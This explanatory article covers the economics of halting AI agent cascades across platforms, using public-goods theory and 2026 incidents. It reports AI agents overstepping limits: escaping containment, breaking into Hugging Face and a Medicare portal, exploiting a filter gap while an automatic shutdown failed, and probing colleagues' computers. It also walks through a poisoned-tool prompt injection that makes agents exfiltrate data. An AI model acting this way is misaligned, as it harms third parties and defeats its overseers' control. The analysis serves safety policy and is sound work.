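# Why individual AI platforms underprovide ecosystem-wide damping

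## Damping agent activity and who pays for it

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions in repeated steps towards a goal. Different companies' agents often use the same models, tools and online services, so a fault in one place can spread to others. Damping is any measure that slows, limits or stops agent activity so that such a disturbance dies out instead of growing. When a company damps its agents, work goes undone and customers may leave. The company bears much of this loss, while the benefit reaches everyone whose systems the disturbance would have hit. Economic theory predicts that competing firms will supply too little of such a good. It is disputed whether this prediction holds for companies that run AI agents, since they also have customers and reputations to protect.

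### How a fault crosses platforms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, and the software around it carries the step out, for instance by calling a tool or running code. The result comes back as text, which the model uses to plan the next step.

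A platform is a company that runs agents for customers or sells access to the models those agents run on. An ecosystem is all the agents, platforms and shared services that can affect one another. Shared services include tool registries, which are public directories where an agent can find a capability it lacks, such as a market price feed or a translation service.

Suppose a price feed in one of these registries goes wrong after an update that looks routine. In the version Reid and colleagues work through, an attacker has planted the fault. The tool still returns the prices agents expect, but its responses now carry a hidden instruction, perhaps to send a copy of the agent's working text to an outside address. Some agents act on it directly. Others summarise the response for an agent at a partner company and include the instruction in the summary. Within hours, agents are following it at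 dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. An accidental bug can spread the same way, with a wrong figure in place of the instruction. A failure that spreads from agent to agent or from platform to platform is called a cascade.

The example is hypothetical, but something close to its first half has happened. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs found attackers stealing passwords and keys through skills.sh, a public registry of instructions that teach agents new tasks. The attackers copied existing entries, waited for the copies to gather downloads, and then added the malicious code. One family of entries had more than 1.7 million installs (a count of installs, not users). Microsoft and Vercel, which owns the registry, removed the entries Zenity had identified,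 but anyone who had already installed one stayed at risk until they deleted it themselves. The case shows how widely a registry can distribute malicious code, though nothing in the account shows the code passing from one agent to another.

A widespread outage is not necessarily a cascade. On 11 November 2026, a Microsoft fault interrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot around the world (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Many people can lose a service at once because they depend on the same provider, and the trouble ends when the provider fixes the fault. In a cascade, the affected agents pass the trouble on, so it can continue after the fault is fixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore advises companies to test how agents behave together, even when each has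 passed its own safety evaluation.

### From a rate limit to a system-wide halt

The two basic forms of damping are throttling, which lowers the rate at which agents may act, and halts, which temporarily stop their activity. A circuit breaker is a rule that triggers either one automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold, as on stock exchanges.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets where agents trade services with one another, proposes circuit breakers whose severity rises with the danger. The table starts with a simpler limit on single agents that Reid and colleagues recommend, then lists the paper's measures in order of severity. It shows how each would apply to the faulty price feed.

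| Measure | Effect in the registry case | Who could order it now |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on one agent's actions, spending or tool calls | An agent stuck in a loop of calls to the feed runs into its limit | The agent's owner or its platform |
| Rate limits or higher charges for very fast agents, or for one part of the market | Agents that trade on price data slow down | Each platform, for its own agents |
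| Quarantine, with tight quotas on resources | Agents that called the feed lose contact with others until someone has checked them | Each platform, for its own agents |
| Shutting off a risky class of functions, or slowing all messages between agents | Agents can no longer call outside tools | Each platform, for its own agents |
| Pause of all non-essential agent activity | Nearly everything stops, on every platform | Nobody |

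Tomašev and colleagues designed the quarantine and the shut-off for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do, but both would also work against a spreading fault. Their circuit breakers would monitor for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources. After a halt, analysts would classify the anomaly and, if necessary, contain it before full operation resumed.

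Stopping an agent also means finding the work it has handed to others. An operator could track those sub-tasks within one market, but in the registry case the poisoned summary may already have reached a partner's agent on another platform, where the first platform cannot stop anything. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that its scheme is meant for a future, integrated network of agents, not the present ecosystem. The scheme needs an operator who can see and stop the whole market. A platform today can take the most drastic step on the list, but that step will cover only its own share of the agents.

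Thresholds are also hard to set. A sensitive breaker will stop harmless surges of activity, while a tolerant one may trip only after the fault has left the platform. Badly coordinated damping can even spread a disturbance, so platforms that each protect themselves do not necessarily protect the ecosystem. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, opens with a fictional crisis of this kind. A bug at one large provider sets off failover, in which software sends requests to another provider when the first refuses or fails. Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the flood of requests for an attack and throttle it. Businesses fall back on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities respond with rolling blackouts. The story is not evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but it illustrates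 how defensive steps that each make sense for the company taking them can together carry a fault from cloud computing into the power grid.

### Who bears the cost and who gets the benefit

Damping affects ordinary users first. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the drawbacks of defences against runaway or abusive use: checks that make abuse expensive also delay legitimate tasks, circuit breakers keep a service available but leave tasks unfinished, and quotas reduce output quality. The platform then loses fees for the work its agents did not do, and it may lose customers. Leakage is the share of halted activity that continues on another platform during the event. Lost later business is the profit that moves to rivals afterwards because one platform halted and they did not. Both are more likely when customers multihome, meaning they use several competing providers at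 once.

Suppose platform A halts its agents ten minutes after the price feed goes bad. Companies on platforms B and C then receive fewer poisoned summaries. This protection is a public good because A has no practical way to withhold it from firms that do not pay, and protecting one company leaves no less protection for others. A's own customers are also safer, and A can charge them for that private benefit. Those who expect too little damping and those who think platforms have enough reason to provide it disagree mainly about how large the private benefit is compared with the public one.

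An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent fills a shared database with near-duplicate text, which makes every other agent's searches less accurate and more expensive. They would charge the agent a fee for each entry, high for redundant text and low for new information, so that its owner bears the cost. A halt is a positive externality because it benefits outsiders who paid nothing for it. If B keeps its agents running and benefits from the calm created at A's expense, B is free riding.

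To underprovide damping is to supply less than the amount at which one more unit would cost society as much as it saves. Take a minute of halting as the unit. Let $c$ be what one more minute costs A and its customers, and let $b_1$ be the damage it spares them. Let $b_2$ to $b_n$ be the damage it spares the other platforms and their customers. If each further minute costs at least as much as the last and saves less, the best length for society is the one at which

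$$c = b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n.$$

If A counts only its own benefit, it stops adding damping where $c = b_1$, before reaching the best amount. Damping can also exceed the best amount, as when a breaker shuts down a hospital's scheduling agents over a false alarm.

Several theoretical works find this gap elsewhere in the economics of AI. In the model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people and firms deciding how much to rely on AI take systemic risk as given, so each ignores its own small contribution to that risk, which a planner acting for everyone would count. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that deploy AI without verifying its work. They keep the efficiency gains, while the added fragility falls on others or on the future. Competition can make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make agents slower and more expensive to run,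 careful agents may lose out to careless ones. These arguments concern how firms ordinarily deploy AI. They give a reason to expect too little damping, but they don't measure what a platform does in the minutes after an alarm.

### A halt that no single company can order

The price feed belongs to what Reid and colleagues call an open environment, where agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. They conclude that when failures spread through such infrastructure, "no single operator can halt the cascade alone." The parts of a remedy exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and emergency response teams already coordinate the handling of conventional cyberattacks. But there is no version that works across platforms. It would have to halt activity across companies and withdraw releases across registries that no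 single operator runs.

As of August 2026, no standards body had brought the operators together to build a shared mechanism for halting agents. The operators also lacked legal cover for responding jointly, and it was unclear what protection a company that triggered a halt would have from liability for the interruption. Customers whose agents stopped for an hour to protect strangers might claim compensation, and an agreement among rivals to stop together would raise competition-law questions. Reid and colleagues leave the legal questions to lawyers and regulators and recommend no policy.

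Their study analyses published research and draws on consultation with practitioners, but it did not test a halt. Some of the open-environment dangers they discuss have not yet appeared at scale. Poisoned tools are better documented, and for these they put prevention first, with publishers signing their releases, registries vetting tools and revoking bad ones, and agents treating whatever a tool returns as untrusted. Halts are needed less often when these defences work well.

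The Australian finding concerns a company's ability to act, while the underprovision argument concerns its willingness. A platform might be willing to halt its agents and still fail to stop a cascade, because other platforms' agents keep running. It might also be able to prevent much of the damage but choose not to, because it would bear the cost itself. The two problems reinforce each other, since a platform has less reason to pay for a halt that achieves little on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the design of system-wide safety controls among the "shared responsibilities" of agent developers and deployers, but sharing a responsibility does not settle who pays for it, which leaves room for free riding.

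### Damping agents and pacing development

Most of the recent public argument about AI companies slowing down has been about pacing, which means slowing the development or release of new models. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Leading figures at OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Within a week, paying subscribers had sued the four companies over an alleged agreement to slow development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Pacing is separate from damping agent activity, since a company could slow its research for a year without interrupting any customer's agent, or halt every agent for an hour without delaying its next model.

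A platform that halts agent activity alone and a company that slows AI development alone face the same incentive problem, because each bears the loss while others share the benefit. Huamani quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the problem when their position in a research race is at stake, but weaker evidence about a halt. A platform that halts for an hour returns with the same product, while a company that stops developing may fall behind permanently, so in this respect damping should do the company much less harm. However, customers notice a halt immediately, and failover can send their requests to a rival within seconds, whereas customers of a company that has slowed its research still have a working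 model. Figures for the business lost in one case therefore cannot be used to estimate the loss in the other.

Rivals should find it easier to police an agreement to halt services than an agreement to pace model development. Outsiders can see whether a service is answering requests, but they cannot easily see how hard a laboratory is working on its next model.

The legal evidence on pacing agreements partly applies to joint halts, because both raise the question of whether rivals may jointly decide to give customers less. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. A joint halt would harm customers more directly by taking away service they already pay for, but it would be brief and tied to a measured emergency. A court could condemn an open-ended pacing agreement and still accept a short joint halt, or it could reject both.

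## The case that competing platforms damp too little

The argument that platforms damp too little comes from the theory of public goods, which economists developed to explain things like taxes, armies and trade associations. If each competing platform counted only its own gains and losses, platforms would halt too seldom, even if the people running them were careful and knew exactly how much harm a cascade would do and how much a halt would prevent.

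### Public goods and the firms that might supply them

Paul Samuelson brought the theory into modern economics in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes his definition of a "collective consumption good" as one "which all enjoy in common". Samuelson also derived a condition for how much of such a good a society should have, and the earlier formula for the best length of a halt is a simple version of it. The condition doesn't determine who would pay for the good.

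*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) starts with firms in a competitive market. All of them would profit if the industry produced less and the price rose. But a firm that cuts its own output loses all of those sales and gets only a small share of the benefit, so it keeps producing and hopes that others will cut. A platform that halts is in much the same position as a firm that cuts its output.

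Let $V$ be the value of a shared good to the whole group, $F$ the fraction of that value one member receives, and $C$ the cost of providing it. By Olson's reasoning, a member gains from providing the good alone only if

$$FV > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad F > \frac{C}{V}.$$

A platform that would suffer 10% of a cascade's damage will therefore halt only if halting saves the ecosystem more than ten times what it costs the platform. Even a platform that meets this condition will usually damp too little, as platform A did.

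Olson calls a benefit inclusive if more firms can enjoy it without reducing anyone's share, as with a tax cut for an industry. A benefit is exclusive if its amount is fixed, as with the sales available at a high price, so that whatever one firm takes the others lose. A halt prevents damage, which is an inclusive benefit, but the customers who leave a halted platform are an exclusive benefit that the platforms still running divide among themselves. When a benefit is exclusive, a single firm that refuses to cooperate can often take everything the others gave up, unless its costs rise steeply as it expands. This exception could matter for AI, because a platform short of computing capacity cannot take on all its rivals' customers at once.

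Olson concluded that large groups, in which nobody notices what one member does, will provide none of a collective good without coercion or some separate reward. If a few companies run most agents, they will notice one another's halts. Olson called the outcome indeterminate for groups of that size in which no member would provide the good alone, since a member that stops contributing may cause the rest to stop as well. He still expected small groups to provide less than the best amount. His theory therefore better supports a prediction that a handful of platforms will damp too little than a prediction that they will not damp at all.

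Olson's account leaves out customers who anticipate a halt. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) modelled traders who know their exchange has a circuit breaker. Because they fear being shut out, they trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can increase the price swings the breaker was meant to limit. In a two-market version, the breaker halts both the main market and a smaller "satellite" market. Traders switch from the main market to the satellite, and price swings shrink on the first and grow on the second.

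Traders in this model move in anticipation of the halt, since neither market stays open during it. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's later review for the British government, goes further, arguing that if price moves in one market trigger the breaker, investors will take their trades and the volatility to substitute markets. The review found little solid evidence that breakers calm markets, and *Coordination of Circuit Breakers*, by Clapham, Gomber and Panz, found the reverse of this migration in German share trading.

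Customers of AI platforms could behave similarly. If a platform publishes the level of activity at which it throttles, customers may rush to submit jobs as activity nears that level, and so trip the breaker sooner. Others may send their work to a rival in advance. However, traders have an unusually strong reason to hurry, because a delayed sale may fetch a much worse price, while a company whose agents sort invoices loses little by waiting an hour.

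### Four platforms facing a cascade

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the incentives work. Four platforms of equal size face a cascade, and each will bear a quarter of the damage. Each platform that halts reduces the total damage by 20, which spares each of the four 5. The halting platform loses 8 in service it does not deliver and 3 in later business, which the platforms that kept running share equally. If all four halt, none loses later business to the others.

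A platform that halts alone gains 5 and loses 11, including 3 in later business that goes to rivals, so it ends up 6 worse off. Society gains 20 and loses only 8, because the rivals' gain offsets the 3, for a net gain of 12. If all four platforms halt, each gains 20 and loses 8, for a net gain of 12 each.

| Platforms that halt | Net result for each one that halts | Net result for each one that keeps running | Total |
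|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | −1 | 13 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 12 | – | 48 |

Suppose three platforms have halted and the fourth is deciding whether to join them. If it halts, it nets 12. If it keeps running, it gets 24, with 15 from the protection the other halts provide and 9 from customers who later leave those platforms. Running is also better when two others halt (13 against 4), when one does (6 against −1) and when none does (0 against −6). So nobody halts, although all four would be better off if everyone did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The advantage of running grows as more platforms halt, because fewer rivals remain to share the departing customers.

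Losing later business worsens the dilemma, but the dilemma would exist even if customers never left, because a platform halting alone would still lose 8 to gain 5. Evidence that customers are loyal would weaken the case for underprovision without refuting it. The case would fail only if a platform's benefit from its own halt rose from 5 to more than 11, for example because its customers would pay extra for the protection.

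The example assumes that a halt only helps other platforms. Moser (1990) pointed out that a halt in one financial market can harm people in another. An investor who holds both shares and futures may be unable to use gains in one market to offset losses in the other. An AI platform's halt could likewise leave a partner's agents waiting for half-finished work, and the 20 would have to be the benefit minus that harm. The example also covers only one event. A platform that expects many more cascades might halt today so that its rivals will halt next time.

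These figures describe an interruption of minutes or hours to deployed agents, not a decision about pacing.

### Halted work that continues elsewhere

In the basic example, activity that stops on one platform stops altogether. If half of it instead moves to a rival and keeps spreading the fault (50% leakage), a halt by one platform alone saves society 10 instead of 20, against a cost of 8. At 60% leakage it saves only 8, and above that level a lone halt costs society more than it saves. The platform's own gain from halting also falls, from 5 without leakage to 2 at 60%, while its costs stay at 11.

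The 60% figure depends on treating the whole 8 as a loss to society. If customers who switch get their work done elsewhere, part of that 8 is fees that go to a rival. If half of the 8 is such fees, and rivals collect them in proportion to the leakage, the break-even point rises to 75%. The 60% figure fits best when switching destroys the value of the work, as when an agent must restart a long task.

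A joint halt avoids the problem because the work has no other platform to move to, unless customers can run agents on their own machines. High leakage therefore strengthens the case for coordination, but it also gives a platform a legitimate reason not to act alone. A company that keeps its agents running may be free riding, or it may have correctly judged that halting alone would achieve nothing.

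### One platform much larger than the rest

Suppose instead that one platform has 70% of the activity and three small ones have 10% each. If all costs and savings scale with size, the large platform's halt saves the ecosystem 56. The platform bears 70% of the damage, so it gains 39.2 from the halt. Its costs are 30.8, so it halts alone, for a net gain of 8.4. In general, a platform with share $s$ gains $80s^2$ from its own halt and bears costs of $44s$, so it halts alone when its share exceeds 55%. This is Olson's condition, since the ratio of the large platform's costs to the ecosystem's savings is 30.8/56, or 0.55.

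The margin is thin, because if more than about 21% of the halted activity moves to the small platforms, the large platform's gain falls below 30.8 and it keeps running too.

When the large platform halts, each small rival avoids 5.6 in damage and gains 2.8 in later business, for a total of 8.4. That equals the profit of the large platform, which is seven times the size and the only one to halt. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but said he meant no moral judgement by the word. There is still too little damping, because the small platforms keep running. If they also halted, society would save another 24 at a cost of 9.6.

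Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reaches a more extreme result for computer systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort. In his model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others do none. That party may not have the lowest costs, so total effort can be too small and the wrong party can be making it. As a group of identical members grows, total effort stays at the level one member would choose alone, while the best level for the group keeps rising. If damping works this way, underprovision becomes more serious as more companies depend on the same ecosystem.

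### A halt that works only if everyone joins

Each halt so far has saved 20 regardless of what the other platforms did. In some cascades, the saving would depend on whether the others halted too. If one platform keeps passing poisoned messages, the other three may catch the fault again as soon as they restart. Suppose halting saves the full 80 if all four platforms do it, and nothing otherwise.

If three platforms have halted, the fourth joins them, because halting nets it 12. If it kept running, it would get 9 in later business but suffer the cascade along with everyone else. But if no other platform has halted, a platform that halts loses 11 and gains nothing. "All halt" and "none halts" are therefore both stable, because no platform gains by changing its choice alone. Jack Hirshleifer analysed such cases in 1983 and called them weakest-link goods. Varian compares them to a city wall that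 is only as good as its lowest point.

The platforms' main problem here is trusting one another to halt. A platform that expects the other three to either all halt or all keep running should halt only if it puts the chance that they halt above about 79%. The good outcome, in which all four halt, would also stop being stable if each halted platform lost more than 4 in later business instead of 3, because the last platform would then gain more than 12 by continuing to run.

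Visible halts can solve the trust problem. Suppose the platforms decide in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did. The last will join if the first three have halted, since 12 is more than 9. The third can foresee this and joins as well, and the same reasoning applies to the second and the first. Varian proves a general result of this kind for weakest-link systems. When the outcome depends on total effort, deciding in turn does not help and can make the outcome worse, because the first to move may leave the effort to the others.

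This reasoning requires platforms to know one another's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg found that when providers of a weakest-link good know only their own costs, several outcomes are possible and even the best is inefficient. Platforms also differ in how much they gain from damping relative to its cost. According to Varian, the party with the least to gain relative to its cost sets the level for the whole system, so reliability tends to fall as more parties join. Among fifty platforms, one small company with little exposure to the cascade could make a halt by the other forty-nine ineffective. It could also demand payment for joining, a danger Olson saw wherever a group needs unanimous participation.

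Many real faults probably fall between the two patterns, with each extra halt helping somewhat and the last few helping most. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) and similar work call such cases "weaker-link" goods. The 2007 paper shows that these goods have a single stable outcome, so the choice between a good and a bad equilibrium arises only in the strict weakest-link case.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, noted that people free ride far less than the standard theory predicts and proposed that many shared goods are not simple sums of individual contributions. Their experiments confirmed that free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, where only the largest single contribution counts. Finding the faulty tool and publishing a fix may be a best-shot task, since everyone can use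 the first good fix. The same platforms could then cooperate readily on a halt while each waited for another to find and fix the fault. However, the experiments cannot show how companies with paying customers would act.

### Damage that falls on outsiders

In the basic example, the four platforms bear the whole loss from a cascade. In practice, many of the victims would be outsiders, such as households that lose electricity when a fault reaches a power utility. If the platforms bear only 40% of the loss, a joint halt still saves 80 in total, but it saves the platforms only 32, or 8 each. Each platform also loses 8 in service during the halt, so the platforms would just break even, while society as a whole would gain 48.

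This change undermines remedies that work in the other cases. The platforms would have no reason to agree to halt together, even if they trusted one another completely. A dominant platform would not step in either, because the gain to a company with 70% of the activity would fall from 39.2 to about 15.7, far below its cost of 30.8. Even a monopolist running every agent would only break even.

To close the gap, someone would have to make platforms account for the outsiders' losses. Varian shows that when reliability depends on the parties' total effort, a fine can do this if it equals the harm to others and falls on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply. Setting such a fine after a cascade would be difficult, because a court or regulator would have to trace the damage across many companies and decide which could have stopped it at the lowest cost.

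### Why stock exchanges keep a costly speed race

In the four-platform example, a firm that acts for the common good loses customers. Firms may also leave a shared problem unsolved even when solving it would win customers. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) makes this argument about US stock exchanges.

These exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news changes a share's value, offers posted earlier are briefly out of date. The traders who posted them race to cancel them while others race to trade at the old price. A lead of a few millionths of a second can decide the winner, so trading firms spend heavily on speed. The paper cites estimates that such races generate about a fifth of trading volume, and puts their cost to investors at around $5 billion a year in share markets alone.

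An exchange could end the race by collecting orders for less than a thousandth of a second and processing them together in an auction. Traders could then withdraw outdated offers before anyone exploited them. Budish and colleagues model how exchanges earn money to find out whether they would choose this design. US rules let every share trade on every exchange and make it easy to find the best price, so an exchange that raises its trading fee loses its orders. The average fee is about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade.

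Selling speed is much more profitable. Only Nasdaq can rent out space beside Nasdaq's own servers, and a fast connection there doesn't help on a rival exchange. The three main exchange groups earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million from fast data and connections in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees.

If one exchange switches to auctions, traders there can offer better prices because they no longer need to cover the risk of losing a race. In the model, all trading moves to that exchange, which can charge a fee for the improvement. Once a second exchange copies the design, competition drives fees back to zero. The exchanges have also lost their income from selling speed, so they are all worse off than before anyone switched.

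If exchanges made this choice only once, each would do at least as well by switching, whatever the others did. But they meet repeatedly, and each can foresee that a brief profit would be followed by the permanent loss of its speed income. Let $\Pi$ be the profit per period of a lone adopter, $R$ an exchange's speed income per period, and $\rho$ the share of all future value that falls before rivals can copy the design. The old design can survive if, for every exchange,

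$$\rho\,\Pi \le R.$$

Quick imitation makes $\rho$ small, which keeps the old design in place. An exchange that earns little from selling speed has the most reason to switch designs, and the record fits this. In 2017, the small Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a delay that would have dealt with the speed race. Larger exchanges opposed it. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and, in 2018, withdrew the proposal.

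Of this model's parts, the conflict between reform and existing income best fits AI platforms. A platform that charges by usage, or sells faster service at a premium, earns money from the activity that damping would limit. It therefore has a reason to resist a permanent cap on how quickly agents may exchange messages, even if the cap would make the ecosystem safer. The speed race costs investors roughly 0.005% of what they trade, which is too little for most of them to organise against. The expected harm from a cascade could be spread just as thinly across people who have never dealt with an AI platform.

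The model fits AI platforms badly where customers are concerned. The first exchange to reform gains all the trading, while the first platform to halt in the four-platform example loses business. Repeated dealings help exchanges preserve a wasteful design, but they could help AI platforms sustain a useful halt. A share is also the same on every exchange, whereas an agent built around one company's AI model may work poorly on another's. The paper therefore does not support the claim that a platform will lose customers if it damps.

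The difference affects the choice of remedy. Budish and colleagues think a regulator could give the first adopter a "push", such as one or two years of protection from imitators, instead of ordering exchanges to change. The better design would then attract customers by itself. A single push would not be enough for halts that customers dislike. In the four-platform example, a platform halting alone would need at least 6 in compensation at every cascade, and the last of the four to join would need 12.

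## The case that platforms have reasons enough of their own

In the four-platform example, a platform that halted alone ended up 6 worse off because its only gain was avoided damage. Real companies have other reasons to slow their agents. If those reasons together were worth more than 6, a platform would halt without any agreement or order, and its halt would also protect outsiders. This argument holds even if companies aren't generous, as long as most of the faults that endanger other people also cost the platform money.

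### Scarce capacity and reliable service

AI companies measure usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do, because every step of an agent's loop is another request. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. The paper treats the resulting congestion as an externality, since customers share the same hardware. But much of this externality falls on the platform's own customers. If a runaway agent slows the service for them, the platform could lose their business, so it has good reason to throttle the agent.

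Scarce capacity therefore gives platforms a motive to stop faults that create heavy traffic, such as agents stuck in loops or floods of repeated requests. It would give them little reason to stop the poisoned price feed, which would create little extra traffic. The motive also depends on how customers pay. An agent stuck in a loop costs the platform money if its owner pays a flat monthly fee, but earns the platform money if the owner pays by the token, at least until the owner sees the bill.

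According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 to protect capacity for existing subscribers using its Astra models. Cheaper plans stayed open, as did the interface that customers' own software, including agents, uses to reach the models. The limit kept out some new customers but did not slow any agent that was already running.

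Monitoring also uses scarce computing capacity. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its research models added roughly 20% to the computing they used. A platform short of hardware therefore has a reason to cut back on the monitoring that would catch less obvious faults, as well as to throttle its heaviest users.

Business customers give platforms a broader motive. A company whose agents pay invoices wants the platform to stop them before they pay the wrong people, and it may pay more for a service that does. The same motive applies to quiet faults that put the customer's own money or data at risk. In the registry example, platform A's customers would want it to stop agents that were sending their working text to a stranger, but they would care less about the poisoned summaries those agents had passed to other firms.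 Most customers would also see a needless halt as a service failure, so a platform that sells reliability will prefer blocking one bad tool to stopping every agent.

### Liability, reputation and the threat of regulation

If a platform had to compensate everyone its agents harmed, it would count their losses as its own. In the four-platform example, one platform's halt spares the other three a total of 15. Let $p$ be the fraction of this harm that the platform would otherwise have to pay for, allowing for victims who never sue or cannot prove their case. A platform deciding whether to halt alone will do so if

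$$5 + 15p > 11, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 0.4.$$

If the other three have already halted, the fourth has more to gain by running, so it halts only if $p$ exceeds 0.8. A liability rule could therefore be strong enough to make one platform halt but too weak to make all four halt.

A victim of a cascade might have to trace the damage through several companies' records, most of which it could not see. Where nobody can trace the harm, $p$ is zero. Even simpler incidents in 2026 were hard to attribute. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the AI evaluator Transluce found agents, apparently OpenAI's, trying to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own, and the department found no sign of damage.

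Reputation has a similar limit, because the company that runs the agents often has the best evidence of what they did. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another late disclosure and quotes OpenAI as saying that neither the company nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fear for its reputation can lead a company to prevent harm, but also to keep quiet about harm that has already happened.

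The pressure is much greater when everyone knows whose agents were responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. A US Senate investigation followed. Companies may hold their agents back to avoid such investigations or stricter laws. However, a new law would bind careful and careless platforms alike, so preventing one is a public good among platforms, and each can leave the restraint to others. The threat also has to be believable. Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow development in September, while President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". That dispute was about the pace of AI development, and it gave platforms little indication of what would happen to one that failed to halt its agents.

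Existing rules concentrate on the worst disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles severe risks from models that the EU's AI Act covers. It defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A cascade that cost 10,000 companies $50,000 each would do $500 million of damage, which is below that threshold.

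A large platform's stake in the ecosystem gives it another reason to act. In the earlier example, a platform with 70% of the activity would halt even if no others did, because so much of the damage would fall on itself and its customers. It would also lose the most if a cascade frightened businesses away from using agents. Unlike liability, this loss does not depend on anyone tracing the fault, since the public may blame AI agents in general. But this gives the platform reason to weigh only its lost sales, which may be small compared with the harm a blackout would do to households.

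### Whom the limits of 2026 protected

AI companies restricted agents repeatedly in 2026, often to protect their own business. TechSpot reported that by late September, Amazon had blocked Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's. Whatever Amazon's reasons, the block protected its own shop but left the agents free to operate everywhere else, so it did not damp any disturbance they might cause there.

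OpenAI announced on its *Security* page on 30 September that it had disrupted a coordinated "distillation" campaign, an attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. Stopping such copying protects OpenAI's product, but the search for it also helps outsiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that OpenAI uses agents and human reviewers to look across customer accounts for distillation, cyberattacks and attempts to make biological weapons. Once a company has built such a system to defend its own business, using it to protect others costs less.

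OpenAI also paused an agent that its own staff were using so that it could build new safeguards, a decision the AI blogger thezvi praised in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. Before redeploying the agent, OpenAI replayed situations in which it had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one such case, the agent had tried to get into other employees' computers without a good reason. The systems at risk in that example were OpenAI's own, and no customer lost service because of the pause.

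In none of these cases did a company stop paying customers' agents in order to protect people on other platforms.

### OpenAI's pauses

The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are better evidence that a company will stop for the sake of outsiders. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It was halting agents, though they were its own.

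OpenAI then slowed its development work. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, then unreleased, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company said its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

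A second escape led to another pause in September. OpenAI had given a research agent an offline copy of the web to search. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reported, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered research agents as well as training. The pause ended on 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞.

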